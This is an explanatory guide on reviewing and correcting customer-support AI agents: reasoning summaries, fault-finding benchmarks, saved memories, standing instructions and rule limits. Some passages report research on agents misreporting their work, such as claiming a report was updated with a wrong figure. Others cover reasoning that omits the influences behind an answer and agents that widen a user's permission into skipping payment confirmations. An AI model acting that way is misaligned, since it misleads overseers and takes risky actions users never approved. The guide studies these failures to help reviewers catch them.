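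Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from supposedly unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. In a rougher keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. A reviewer who can read only the reply may therefore miss influences that are visible in the reasoning.

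A support agent gets most of its information from searches and tools, and stated reasoning seems to be less complete when it draws on those sources. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's preferences. They put the same evidence either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among answers that followed the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring the answer when the evidence came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

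One remedy is to tell the model to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This instruction narrowed the difference in unstated influence between tools and user messages for seven models but widened it for four. For four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna read transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to a preference, a job somewhat like Gaia's. Adding the reasoning to the transcript helped slightly when the preference came from the user, but had no detectable benefit when the preference came from a tool.

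None of these experiments used support conversations, and real agents' reasoning summaries may well be more complete, since there is less reason to leave out a returns article than a planted hint. The results still suggest how to use a summary. If it mentions an article, the reviewer can check the log to see whether the agent retrieved that article and what it says. The reviewer can't conclude that an old standing instruction had no effect just because the summary omits it. To find out, the reviewer can remove the instruction in a test version and rerun the question enough times to see whether the error becomes rarer.

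Gorgias lets reviewers rate the explanation separately from the answer. The thumbs up or down under the reasoning summary is meant only to rate how well the summary explains the reply, and a reviewer who gives a thumbs down can say what was wrong with it. This is useful because an agent can give a correct answer with a poor explanation. However, reviewers can judge only whether an explanation is clear and fits the log, so one that is convincing but incomplete can still get a high rating.

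The agent's reports of its own actions also need checking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that replied "Done—report updated". The saved report put the user's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

They also planted faults in other runs, including actions that had no effect on the stored data. Two AI judges that received the full trace flagged faultless runs slightly more often than runs with this fault. The researchers' own system, Sauron, compared the trace with the stored data and perfectly separated the runs with this fault from the faultless ones. If an agent says it has issued a refund, a reviewer should therefore check the payment system as well as the trace.

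### How well people and models find the faulty step

Finding the faulty step takes people a long time. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents working on research questions. In each run, they looked for the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first labels. Barke and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for each retail conversation. At that rate, diagnosing the 90 bad conversations that the AI judge caught in the previous section's example would take 30 hours. A reviewer who knows the business and wants only the main cause would probably be faster.

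The 184 runs became a benchmark called Who&When. In 2025, the best automatic method found the exact step in 14.2% of them. By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reached 52.7% with GLM-5.2. Its system identifies which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks the suspicious steps and traces how each error spread. It then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, but a second agent overlooked an entry in it, and the final answer was five instead of six. The system correctly identified the second agent's reading of the table as the cause.

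When GLM-5.2 read the whole log in one pass, it found the exact step in 17.9% of runs. It got within three steps of the error in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for the full system. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single pass did better than the full system on this looser measure. A simple AI judge may therefore be nearly as useful as an elaborate one for a reviewer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

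Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of its text runs, compared with 69.7% for a single pass. These figures need caution because, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark's creators took successful runs and inserted an error that made them fail. This makes the true cause certain, but it can leave traces of the editing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that in the runs of one text-game agent, no reasoning follows the inserted error. A judge could therefore score 99.7% there just by choosing the final step that contains any reasoning.

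TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is harder because a judge has to find every error in a trace and name its type. It contains 148 traces from web research and software repair, with 841 errors labelled by people. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type right for 11% of errors. In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues reported that Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol got both right for 44% of errors on web research and 10% on software repair. The same model got 22% and 4% in a single pass. Counting only the place, Sauron was right for 73% of errors on web research and 43% on software repair. It cost nearly $6 per trace.

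The retail failures that Barke and colleagues labelled are closer to customer service. Their system, AgentRx, turns the shop's policy and the tools' specifications into checks, runs them at each step and gives the violations to an AI judge. With GPT-5 as the judge, this raised the share of faulty steps found from 29.9% to 42.7%. A cheaper variant did about as well at $0.18 per conversation, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

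However, the system did not correctly label any of the failures with the most common cause, the agent lacking complete information. A check can easily catch a tool call that breaks a rule but has more trouble detecting a question the agent never asked, so human reviewers should probably look for unasked questions themselves.

Length also matters a great deal. The retail conversations had a median of 36 steps. On runs by an agent that diagnoses cloud outages, which had a median of three steps, GPT-5 found the faulty step 80.2% of the time without extra help. An AI assistant may therefore be quite reliable at explaining a short exchange about opening hours, but much less reliable at explaining a long refund dispute, where a reviewer needs the help more.

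Better diagnosis seems to lead to better corrections. Deng and colleagues fed their system's findings into Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past runs into written procedures for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when Trace2Skill ran without the findings.

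## Corrections saved as memories for similar conversations

If an error occurs only in one kind of conversation, the reviewer can save the correction as a memory. The system searches the saved memories and gives the model only those that seem to fit the current conversation. This keeps the model's input short even when a business has saved hundreds of corrections, but a correction has no effect if the search misses it.

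### Ada's Coaching, step by step

Ada's *Coaching tools* gives the example of an agent that should find out whether a customer is in the US or Canada before it answers a question about shipping. Suppose the agent has just promised a customer in Toronto two-day delivery, which the business offers only in the US. The reviewer would correct this in four steps:

1. Open the conversation, hover over the agent's message or one of its logged decisions, and click "Provide coaching". In an older version of Ada's *Coaching tools*, the company recommends picking the message to change what the agent writes, and the decision to change what it does.
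2. Check the field "When replying to", which describes the situations the correction is for. Ada fills it in automatically from the conversation, and the reviewer can edit it.
3. Choose what the agent should do at this point. Here the choice is "Send a message", with an instruction of up to 500 characters to ask first which country the customer is in.
4. Save the coaching and try it in a test conversation.

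From then on, the agent considers the correction in conversations that look similar. It does the same with coaching that a reviewer saves from a simulated conversation.

"Send a message" is one of six behaviours the reviewer can choose. The others are handing off, using a particular knowledge base article, running a particular tool, and starting a Process or a Playbook, which are two kinds of routine prebuilt by the business. Ada's *Best practices* describes an agent that hands off whenever a customer might need a replacement bank card. The reviewer corrects this by choosing the article on reshipping cards. Another agent answers cancellation requests with a generic promise to connect the customer to support, so the reviewer has it acknowledge the request before handing off.

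Ada advises reviewers to describe one specific scenario in each piece of coaching and to avoid multi-step instructions that depend on facts the agent won't have. It offers custom instructions for rules that apply to every conversation. The shipping correction fits this advice because it only adds one question. But that question would annoy a customer who has already mentioned living in Toronto, so a careful reviewer would add "unless the customer has already said".

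Coaching works only on decisions that the agent's reasoning produced. Reviewers can't coach:

- messages from customers or from human support staff
- system events, such as the start and end of a conversation
- automatic fillers like "Let me look into that for you"
- standard replies during a Playbook, where they have to coach the Playbook step instead
- searches of the knowledge base that found nothing

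The last restriction probably helps, because an empty search often means an article is missing, and a memory would only hide the gap.

Reviewers can later open a conversation in which the agent used the coaching and answer "Should this coaching have been applied here?" Ada says the answers refine the agent's understanding of when to use the coaching, and suggests that reviewers focus on cases where it was used wrongly or unexpectedly. Ada doesn't explain what an answer changes inside the system. The question appears only where the agent used the coaching, so reviewers can't use it to report a conversation where the agent should have used the coaching but didn't.

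### Memories in ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs, a vendor best known for synthetic voices, stores each memory as a one-sentence summary, written to be easy to find in a search, and a full text with the policy, steps or links the agent should follow. A reviewer usually creates a memory by chatting with a separate "coach" agent, which drafts it for approval. For example, the reviewer might ask the coach to add that refunds within 30 days are processed automatically.

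An Ada memory is closely tied to one moment in a past conversation and one of six behaviours, while an ElevenLabs memory is more like a very short article, and the model must infer how to apply it. ElevenLabs keeps earlier versions when someone updates a memory. A memory can also have an optional expiry date, which suits a temporary rule, such as the last shipping date before Christmas, that a reviewer would otherwise have to remember to delete. The company still advises businesses to check their memories for duplicates and outdated information. The feature was in alpha, an early test stage, when ElevenLabs wrote this documentation.

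### How the system finds a matching memory

Ada and ElevenLabs don't publish their exact search methods. Many research systems use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If q is the vector of the new message and m is the vector of a memory's description, their cosine similarity is

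similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts have little in common. The system retrieves a memory if the similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.80.

Suppose that three messages get these scores against the shipping memory:

| Customer's message | Should the agent ask for the country? | Similarity |
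| --- | --- | --- |
| "How much is shipping?" | Yes | 0.88 |
| "Where is my parcel?" | No | 0.82 |
| "Could you send one to my sister?" | Yes | 0.76 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the system wrongly retrieves the memory for the lost-parcel conversation and fails to retrieve it for the gift conversation. With a threshold of 0.75, it would retrieve the memory for all three conversations, and with 0.85, only for the first. No threshold gets all three right, because the lost-parcel conversation scores higher than the gift conversation. The reviewer would have to change the description or save a second memory about gifts.

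Some systems have no threshold and always retrieve a fixed number of memories. One agent in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about medical records and always receives the four closest past cases, even if none is very close. Other systems let the language model choose. The system in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) stores feedback in text files, and the model reads the list of file names and opens those that look relevant. This is easy for a person to check, but a badly named file is as hard to find as a badly described memory.

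### The recall and precision of a correction

Suppose that in one month there are 200 conversations in which the agent should ask for the customer's country. The system retrieves the shipping memory in 170 of them, and also in 80 other conversations where the question is out of place. Recall is the share of the right conversations that the memory reaches, and precision is the share of retrievals that are right:

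recall = 170 / 200 = 85%

precision = 170 / (170 + 80) = 68%

A broader description usually raises recall and lowers precision, while a narrower one does the opposite. The numbers might look like this:

| "When replying to" | Retrieved correctly | Missed | Retrieved by mistake | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A question about shipping costs or times | 170 | 30 | 80 | 85% | 68% |
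| Anything about delivery | 195 | 5 | 300 | 98% | 39% |
| A question about shipping costs before ordering | 90 | 110 | 10 | 45% | 90% |

The best description depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The broad description avoids 25 misses but adds 220 mistaken retrievals, so it beats the original only if a miss is at least about nine times as bad as a mistaken retrieval. That is plausible here, because a mistaken retrieval means one needless question for the customer, while a miss can lead to a wrong price. If the memory told the agent to refund customers without a return, mistaken retrievals would cost money, and the narrow description would probably be the best of the three. Several narrow memories can cover more of the right conversations than one can, and lose less precision than a broad description, but someone has to maintain them all.

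Precision is much easier to measure than recall. Ada lists the conversations where the agent used a piece of coaching (though not yet the effect on results), so a reviewer can read 50 of them and count the mistakes. The list doesn't include conversations where the agent should have used the coaching but didn't. To find those, the reviewer has to read a random sample or search the log for words like "shipping", which will miss the conversation about the gift for the sister.

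The model also may not follow a memory after it is retrieved. If it follows retrieved memories 90% of the time, the correction works in 153 of the 200 conversations, or about 77%.

### Evidence that saved corrections help

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this idea in *MemPrompt*. They gave GPT-3 a growing table of questions it had misunderstood, each with feedback from a simulated user. For example, GPT-3 might answer "What word is similar to good?" with a word that sounds like "good", and the simulated user would explain that they wanted a word with a similar meaning. For each new question, the system found the closest match in the table and, if the similarity passed a threshold, added the stored feedback to the new question. The method relies on the model making similar errors on similar questions.

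On a set of word questions like this one, GPT-3 interpreted 37% of the questions correctly without the memory and 98% with it. Filling the prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit reached 80%, at about three times the cost. On unscrambling words, however, filling the prompt worked as well as searching the memory (91% against 90%). A business with only a few corrections may therefore gain little from searching for the relevant ones.

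The search had more trouble with moral judgments. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying while at a party both involve lying to an authority, but the descriptions share almost no words. Accuracy was 34.4% without memory and 38.5% with an ordinary similarity search. It rose to 45.2% when another model first guessed what feedback was needed and the system searched for that. In a sample of cases where GPT-3 still misread the situation, bad retrieval contributed to about a third.

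GPT-3 is now a very old model. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) report a more recent test, also much closer to customer service, in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company, which sells the memory system they tested. A banking agent attempted 97 tasks four times each, with a simulated customer and about 700 policy documents to search. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". Across all four attempts, corrections raised the success rate from 6.4% to 17.0% for Mistral Large and from 24.8% to 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The agents with and without memory began at about the same level, and the gap between them grew as the memory filled. With Sonnet, the agent with memory solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

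These gains are large, but the conditions were favourable. The corrections were always right, and each task came back with the same underlying problem, although the simulated customer might phrase it differently. The experiment shows that corrections help when a situation recurs, but gives little evidence about new situations. The agent also sometimes failed tasks it had already solved. After solving a task on one attempt, it had a 65% chance of solving it on the next with Mistral, compared with 83% with Sonnet.

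Tablan and colleagues also checked whether the new rules disrupted tasks the agent could already do. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral solved at least once without memory, it still solved 10 with corrections, a drop small enough to be due to chance. They accept that a rule general enough to be useful can also be wrongly applied to a situation that only looks similar.

### Corrections that spread too far

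When the search retrieves a memory by mistake, the model could in principle ignore it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLVF* with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts, such as "for specific Python coding questions, respond with only a code snippet". They put the feedback in the prompt of a small model, Mistral-7B, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant. They scored how far the model's answers moved towards the feedback on relevant questions, and how much they changed on questions where the feedback didn't apply.

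| Method | Relevant questions (higher is better) | Other questions (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Retraining on examples of both kinds | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When the model first reasoned about whether a comment was relevant, it made half as many unwanted changes, but also about 40% fewer of the wanted ones. Retraining gave the best balance, but a reviewer can't retrain a model for every comment.

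Current models are much better at following instructions, but they still apply corrections too broadly. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents saved notes about this, and in later sessions they faced high-stakes tasks, including payments, where they should have checked first. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81% of cases and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task.

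Part of the problem was how the agents wrote the notes. An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. For example, if a user wrote "No need to check with me" about one clean-up, the note might turn it into a general rule never to ask for confirmation. But the models also applied instructions too broadly when they received the original conversation instead of a note. The two models then acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases, usually less often than with notes.

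The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, and the system loaded every note automatically. A similarity search would probably have kept a note about to-do files away from a payment, but it would help less with closely related requests. If a reviewer says the agent shouldn't have asked for a photo of a broken mug, an automatic draft might say that customers don't need to prove damage, and the search would retrieve that note for a broken television too. Reviewers should therefore compare the text that Ada or ElevenLabs drafts with what they meant. Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note didn't consistently predict unsafe behaviour, so reading the draft is not enough. It also helps to test the correction on a few conversations where it should not apply.

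Corrections to tone can also affect decisions. When users asked for kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes about the request. It later missed the error in 29% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%. A business that coaches its agent to be more sympathetic about cancellations should check that the agent hasn't also become more generous with refunds.

Records of past mistakes can help identify which memories to delete. Xiong and colleagues had three GPT-4o-mini agents save past tasks and their answers as examples for later tasks. When a new task resembled an old one, the agents closely copied the stored answer, even if it was wrong. The medical-records agent was 16.9% accurate with a fixed set of correct examples, 13.0% when it saved everything, and 38.9% when it saved only answers that matched the correct one. This check against the correct answers stood in for human review.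 Deleting memories that had repeatedly led to bad answers raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%.

The benefit of deleting memories this way depended on accurate judgments of which results were good. For an agent that detects network attacks, the deletions raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when those judgments were correct, but cut it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model made them. Ada asks reviewers whether coaching belonged in a conversation, and their answers could be a more reliable record than a language model's judgments.

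### Outdated and conflicting memories

A valid memory can still produce a bad result if the agent applies it in the wrong context. *SHIELDA* (2025), a classification of failures in AI agents, separates this problem from outdated memories. The reviewer should fix it by changing the description of when the memory applies. If the memory is outdated, someone has to rewrite or delete it, and adding a newer one may not be enough.

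In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found that models can repeat an outdated answer even when they are also given the current one. They gave two models four numbered statements, including the one that answered the question, and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one of those three with an older version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error repeated the old answer.

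These are small models, and the old answers were often true while the new ones were invented. For example, one update replaced Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The effect may be weaker for a shipping policy, which the model is less likely to know from training.

Dates can make the problem worse. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) at PayPal gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside current information from an authoritative source. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain outdated note, but it did so in up to 100% of cases when the researchers made the note look newer than the current information. A date one day later was enough to cause a jump, though clearly labelling the text as a note prevented this. So if a reviewer fixes a typo in an old memory after the policy has changed, giving that memory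 a new date could lead the agent to follow the old policy. All four models tested were almost always right when the system settled the conflict before showing them anything.

Some policy changes make a memory obsolete without mentioning it. Suppose the business introduces the same prices and delivery times in both countries. Nothing in the announcement contradicts the shipping memory, but the agent will keep asking customers where they are. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such scenarios from conversations with a personal assistant. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. In cases where a later message implied a new value for the same fact, such as the user's home city, the model answered correctly 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old value still held. When the question assumed the old value, the model's answer corrected it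 only 30% of the time. Customers often ask about a policy as they remember it, so this weakness matters for support agents too.

Most dedicated memory systems did no better. One system, LightMem, often found the old entry when new information arrived, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Chao and colleagues' prototype keeps, replaces or retires each related memory as new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. A business can do something similar by hand if someone searches the memories for everything that depends on a policy whenever that policy changes.

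### Memories that a model rewrites

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that a model can perform much worse after repeatedly rewriting its accumulated memories into fewer, more general ones. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, then had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles. It still solved all of them when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once.

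One reason was that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, so lessons for one kind of puzzle interfered with others. Newer models had the same problem on a longer series of puzzles. With Claude Sonnet 5, an agent that managed its own memory improved from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can return after it is deleted, because the agent has stored the results of acting on the rule and derives the same rule from them again. Their alternative keeps only the records of what happened and writes new guidance for each task. It had a higher overall success rate than the other memory designs they tested and needed the fewest model calls on average.

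Businesses have good reason to keep the conversation behind each correction, because a correction can lose a condition such as "only for customers in Canada" when its text is merged or shortened. Ada links every piece of coaching to its source conversation, and ElevenLabs keeps earlier versions of a memory, so a reviewer can check whether a condition is missing.

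## Corrections written as instructions, articles and procedures

A memory is too narrow to correct a wrong fact, a bad habit across many topics or a muddled way of handling a complex request. Fin's training lesson on managing guidance divides this work among three written forms. Articles in the knowledge base supply the facts, guidance (Intercom's name for standing instructions) shapes how the agent behaves, and procedures set out the steps for multi-step requests.

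The broken parcel case could need any of these three corrections. If the returns article is outdated, it needs an edit. If the article is right but the agent answers an upset customer with three cheerful paragraphs, an instruction about tone is the better fix. If the agent has to look up the order, check the delivery date, issue a refund and confirm the amount, the business should write a procedure. According to the lesson, guidance will never fix a wrong or missing article. That is a little too strong. A reviewer could put the new returns rule in a standing instruction and it would often work, but the old article would still contradict it.

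### How Fin uses a standing instruction

In Fin, a piece of guidance is a plain-language text of up to 2,500 characters, with a title and a category such as communication style or clarification. According to Fin's help page, the agent decides which pieces are relevant on every turn and applies those. An instruction can therefore fail because the agent doesn't select it or because the model receives it but doesn't follow it. In *Fin Guidance best practices*, Sher describes following an instruction as "a judgment call" by the language model, and Fin's help page warns that guidance "does not strictly control behavior".

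Sher also warns that guidance works best when one message gets one reply. An instruction to refuse a customer's first request for a handoff and grant the second may fail. Research on long conversations supports this warning. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a test called SEQUOR, in which models had to follow rules about style, language or format for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one rule and by more than 38% with several. In an older test, MMMT-IF, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points on average, so part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered through a long text. Fin selects its guidance again on every turn, which may reduce this decline.

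Another sensible-looking instruction that fails is "If you don't know the answer, escalate to a human". Sher explains that Fin checks guidance before it searches the help content, so it can't yet determine whether any article answers the question. A reviewer can instead name the topics that the articles don't cover, for example "hand off questions about customs duties". In Fin's training lesson, however, the agent scans both the conversation and the help content before it applies guidance. Intercom may have changed the process since Sher wrote. A business can test the instruction by asking its agent a few questions that none of its articles answer.

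A correction can also cause new errors. Fin's newer page on best practices gives the example of an instruction to share a YouTube video whenever one is available. The agent can't check whether a video exists, so it may invent a link. An instruction to write out every web address in full can also produce wrong links, because the model sometimes makes mistakes when spelling out an address. Sher adds that "Always answer in British English" can lead Fin to answer Italian customers in English.

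Sher gives a limit of 100 active pieces of guidance per workspace (a business's Intercom account), because too many make answers slower and less accurate and cause conflicts. Fin's current help page lists a limit of 1,000 pieces, with no separate limit for active ones. In *Guidance Limitation*, Afton (2026) asked Intercom's user forum how to work around the cap of 100. Another user, Jon Vaughan, replied that the cap applies to the guidance active in one conversation, so a business can have more by dividing its guidance by audience and channel. That would reconcile the two figures, but Vaughan's reply is not official documentation.

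Sher recommends one objective per instruction, but on the same page advises businesses near the limit to combine related instructions. Combining two instructions saves a slot, though the model still has to follow both.

### Rules that contradict each other

Sher illustrates conflict with two rules about billing. The first tells Fin to offer customers on the Pro plan a one-time 15% credit if they report a billing error or are unhappy with a recent charge. The second tells Fin to hand off every conversation that mentions terms such as "refund", "billing error" or "overcharge", and not to offer credits. Each rule is reasonable alone, and they only clash for some customers:

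| Customer's plan and message | Credit rule applies | Handoff rule applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro: "My last bill was higher than I expected" | Yes | No |
| Another plan: "This is an overcharge" | No | Yes |
| Pro: "There is a billing error" | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer who tests each rule with a message like the first or second will see that both rules work. With the third message, Fin might offer the credit, hand off the conversation or do both, and the result might differ the next time. Clearer wording won't help until the business decides what should happen in such cases. For example, it could keep the credit for customers who are merely unhappy, hand off all reported errors, and rewrite both rules to match.

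The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules, because n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty rules form 190 pairs and 100 rules form 4,950, which is too many to check by hand. Fin has an "Optimize" button that checks a piece of guidance for contradictions, redundancy and ambiguity, though Intercom doesn't publish how many of these problems it catches.

Some rules interfere with each other even though they are logically compatible. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of 22 instructions about format, length, wording and content. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the other 216, about 12% failed significantly more often than expected from the success rates for each instruction alone. The model they tested could write exactly five bullet points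 or add a section on assumptions, but it never did both. It gave no warning when it dropped an instruction, so a business would have to read the answers to notice.

### Conditions in the data and conditions in the text

A business can limit a rule to Pro customers in two ways. It can write "if the customer is on the Pro plan" into the instruction and let the model apply the condition. Or it can attach the instruction to an audience, a group of customers defined by the business's data. Fin then includes the instruction only in conversations with customers in that group.

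Hiding a rule is more reliable, because the model can't misapply a rule it never receives. A business can also easily separate the two billing rules this way, applying the credit rule to Pro customers and the handoff rule to everyone else. Since October 2026, it can also restrict guidance to its office hours or to the time outside them, so the agent doesn't promise a quick human reply when the office is closed.

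The filter ensures that this instruction won't lead Fin to credit customers on other plans, but Fin may still fail to select or follow it for a Pro customer. The filter also depends on accurate data. If a Pro customer writes from an address that the business doesn't recognise, Fin will probably not receive the Pro instruction. Many conditions appear only in the conversation, for instance that the parcel was a gift or that the customer has already tried a restart. The reviewer has to write those into the instruction and rely on the model to apply them.

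Guidance applies everywhere unless someone restricts it. Fin's training lesson describes a business that uses only live chat and tells its agent to keep replies short. When the business later adds email, the instruction shortens the emails too.

### How compliance falls as instructions accumulate

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a widely cited test. The researchers asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words, each counting as one instruction, and measured how many appeared. With 500 words, the best model included 68%. The strongest reasoning models were almost perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped off early. With 150 to 200 words, most models were noticeably more likely to omit those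 late in the list.

This test is now mostly too easy for newer models. Arize, which sells monitoring software, reran it in May 2026 and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 kept 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.

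A business shouldn't conclude that its agent can follow 5,000 support rules. Including a word is easy, and one required word rarely conflicts with another. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used more varied rules and found much lower limits. Models wrote short essays with a set length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, no exclamation marks, and a growing list of words to include or avoid. The table gives the share of answers that followed every rule:

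| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

This is a much stricter measure than the share of rules followed. If a model follows each rule with probability p, and the rules don't affect each other, it follows all n of them with probability

P(all rules followed) = pⁿ

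A model that follows each rule 99% of the time would break at least one of 100 rules in 63% of its answers. But this accumulation of small error rates explains only part of the fall in the table. Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules corresponds to following each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its answers would be perfect with 40 rules, but only 24% were, which corresponds to about 96.5% per rule. The model therefore also became less reliable on each rule as the list grew.

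Eliav also varied the layout and position of the rules, and found no layout that was consistently best. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by up to 6.6 points for some models and lowered it by up to 8.7 for others. Eliav recommends splitting up the rules or adding a separate check once a prompt has about 40 of them, because rewording them is unlikely to help much.

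Anand and Chattaraj measured the share of instructions followed, which also fell quickly as instructions were added. Three models each followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. These figures understate how well the models would follow a carefully written set, because the researchers chose instructions at random and left the impossible pairs in. A random 20 of the 22 instructions contains about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs on average. With five instructions, where impossible pairs are much rarer, the models followed 82 to 85%.

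How reliably a support agent follows its rules depends on how many reach the model at once, not on the total number. A business with 100 active pieces of guidance may have only a dozen that fit a particular message. But rules about tone, spelling and length fit almost every message, so a reviewer who adds a style rule after each small annoyance makes the agent slightly less reliable at following all the others.

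An AI judge may miss the decline. Kutomanov cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which an AI judge found that 66% of answers followed all ten of their instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements found 21%. The business should use a program to check any rule that a program can check, such as a 1,000-character limit on replies.

### Reviewers as authors of instructions

The people who write these instructions usually know their business well but have less experience with language models. In an early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023), ten people without a background in AI tried to improve a chatbot by changing its instructions. They experimented unsystematically, drew general conclusions from single successes or failures, and expected the model to take instructions as a person would.

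*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis and colleagues, 2023) let people praise, criticise or rewrite a chatbot's reply, then turned their feedback into a written principle. The study's 14 participants found this easier and less mentally demanding than writing the principles themselves. Many coaching tools now work similarly, with a model drafting the correction for a reviewer to approve.

Intercom's advice addresses some of the same habits. Intercom advises authors to state when the rule applies, give a complete command, address the agent as "you" and include a concrete example. If they forbid something, they should also say what to do instead. The advice is sensible, but Intercom doesn't publish measurements of how much it helps, and one of Sher's examples goes wrong. Sher simplifies an instruction to hand off customers who want refunds, returns or exchanges into one that mentions only refunds. The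 new version is clearer, but it changes the policy.

Automatically rewriting instructions seems to help weaker models most. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group a set of instructions by type, merge those that overlapped and note which should take priority in a conflict. For sets of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised compliance by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no clear effect for Sonnet 4.6 itself. With 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini still failed to follow about two-thirds of them after the rewrite.

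### New and edited articles

If the agent gets a fact wrong, editing the relevant article corrects every answer that draws on it. The edit may take time to reach the agent if the business keeps its articles in another system. Fin copied changes from connected sources once a day until November 2026. According to its changelog, it now copies them within minutes.

Sometimes the agent uses the wrong article even though the right one exists. On Gorgias' review screen, reviewers can rate a source's relevance to the conversation with a thumbs up or down. For help articles and other knowledge, the rating affects how much priority the agent gives that source in similar conversations. A rating on a skill, which contains the agent's main instructions, only helps Gorgias monitor and improve quality over time, so a reviewer still needs to edit the text to correct a bad skill.

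A relevant source can also be wrong. The outdated returns article is relevant to a broken parcel, so a reviewer who follows the rating question literally would give it a thumbs up and make the agent rely on it more. A thumbs down might keep the article out of similar conversations, but the agent could still use the false sentence when a customer asks about damaged goods in some other way. Editing the article corrects the information for both kinds of conversation. If the agent missed a source, the reviewer can name it, which coaches the agent to retrieve it for similar questions. If no such source exists, Gaia can help draft one.

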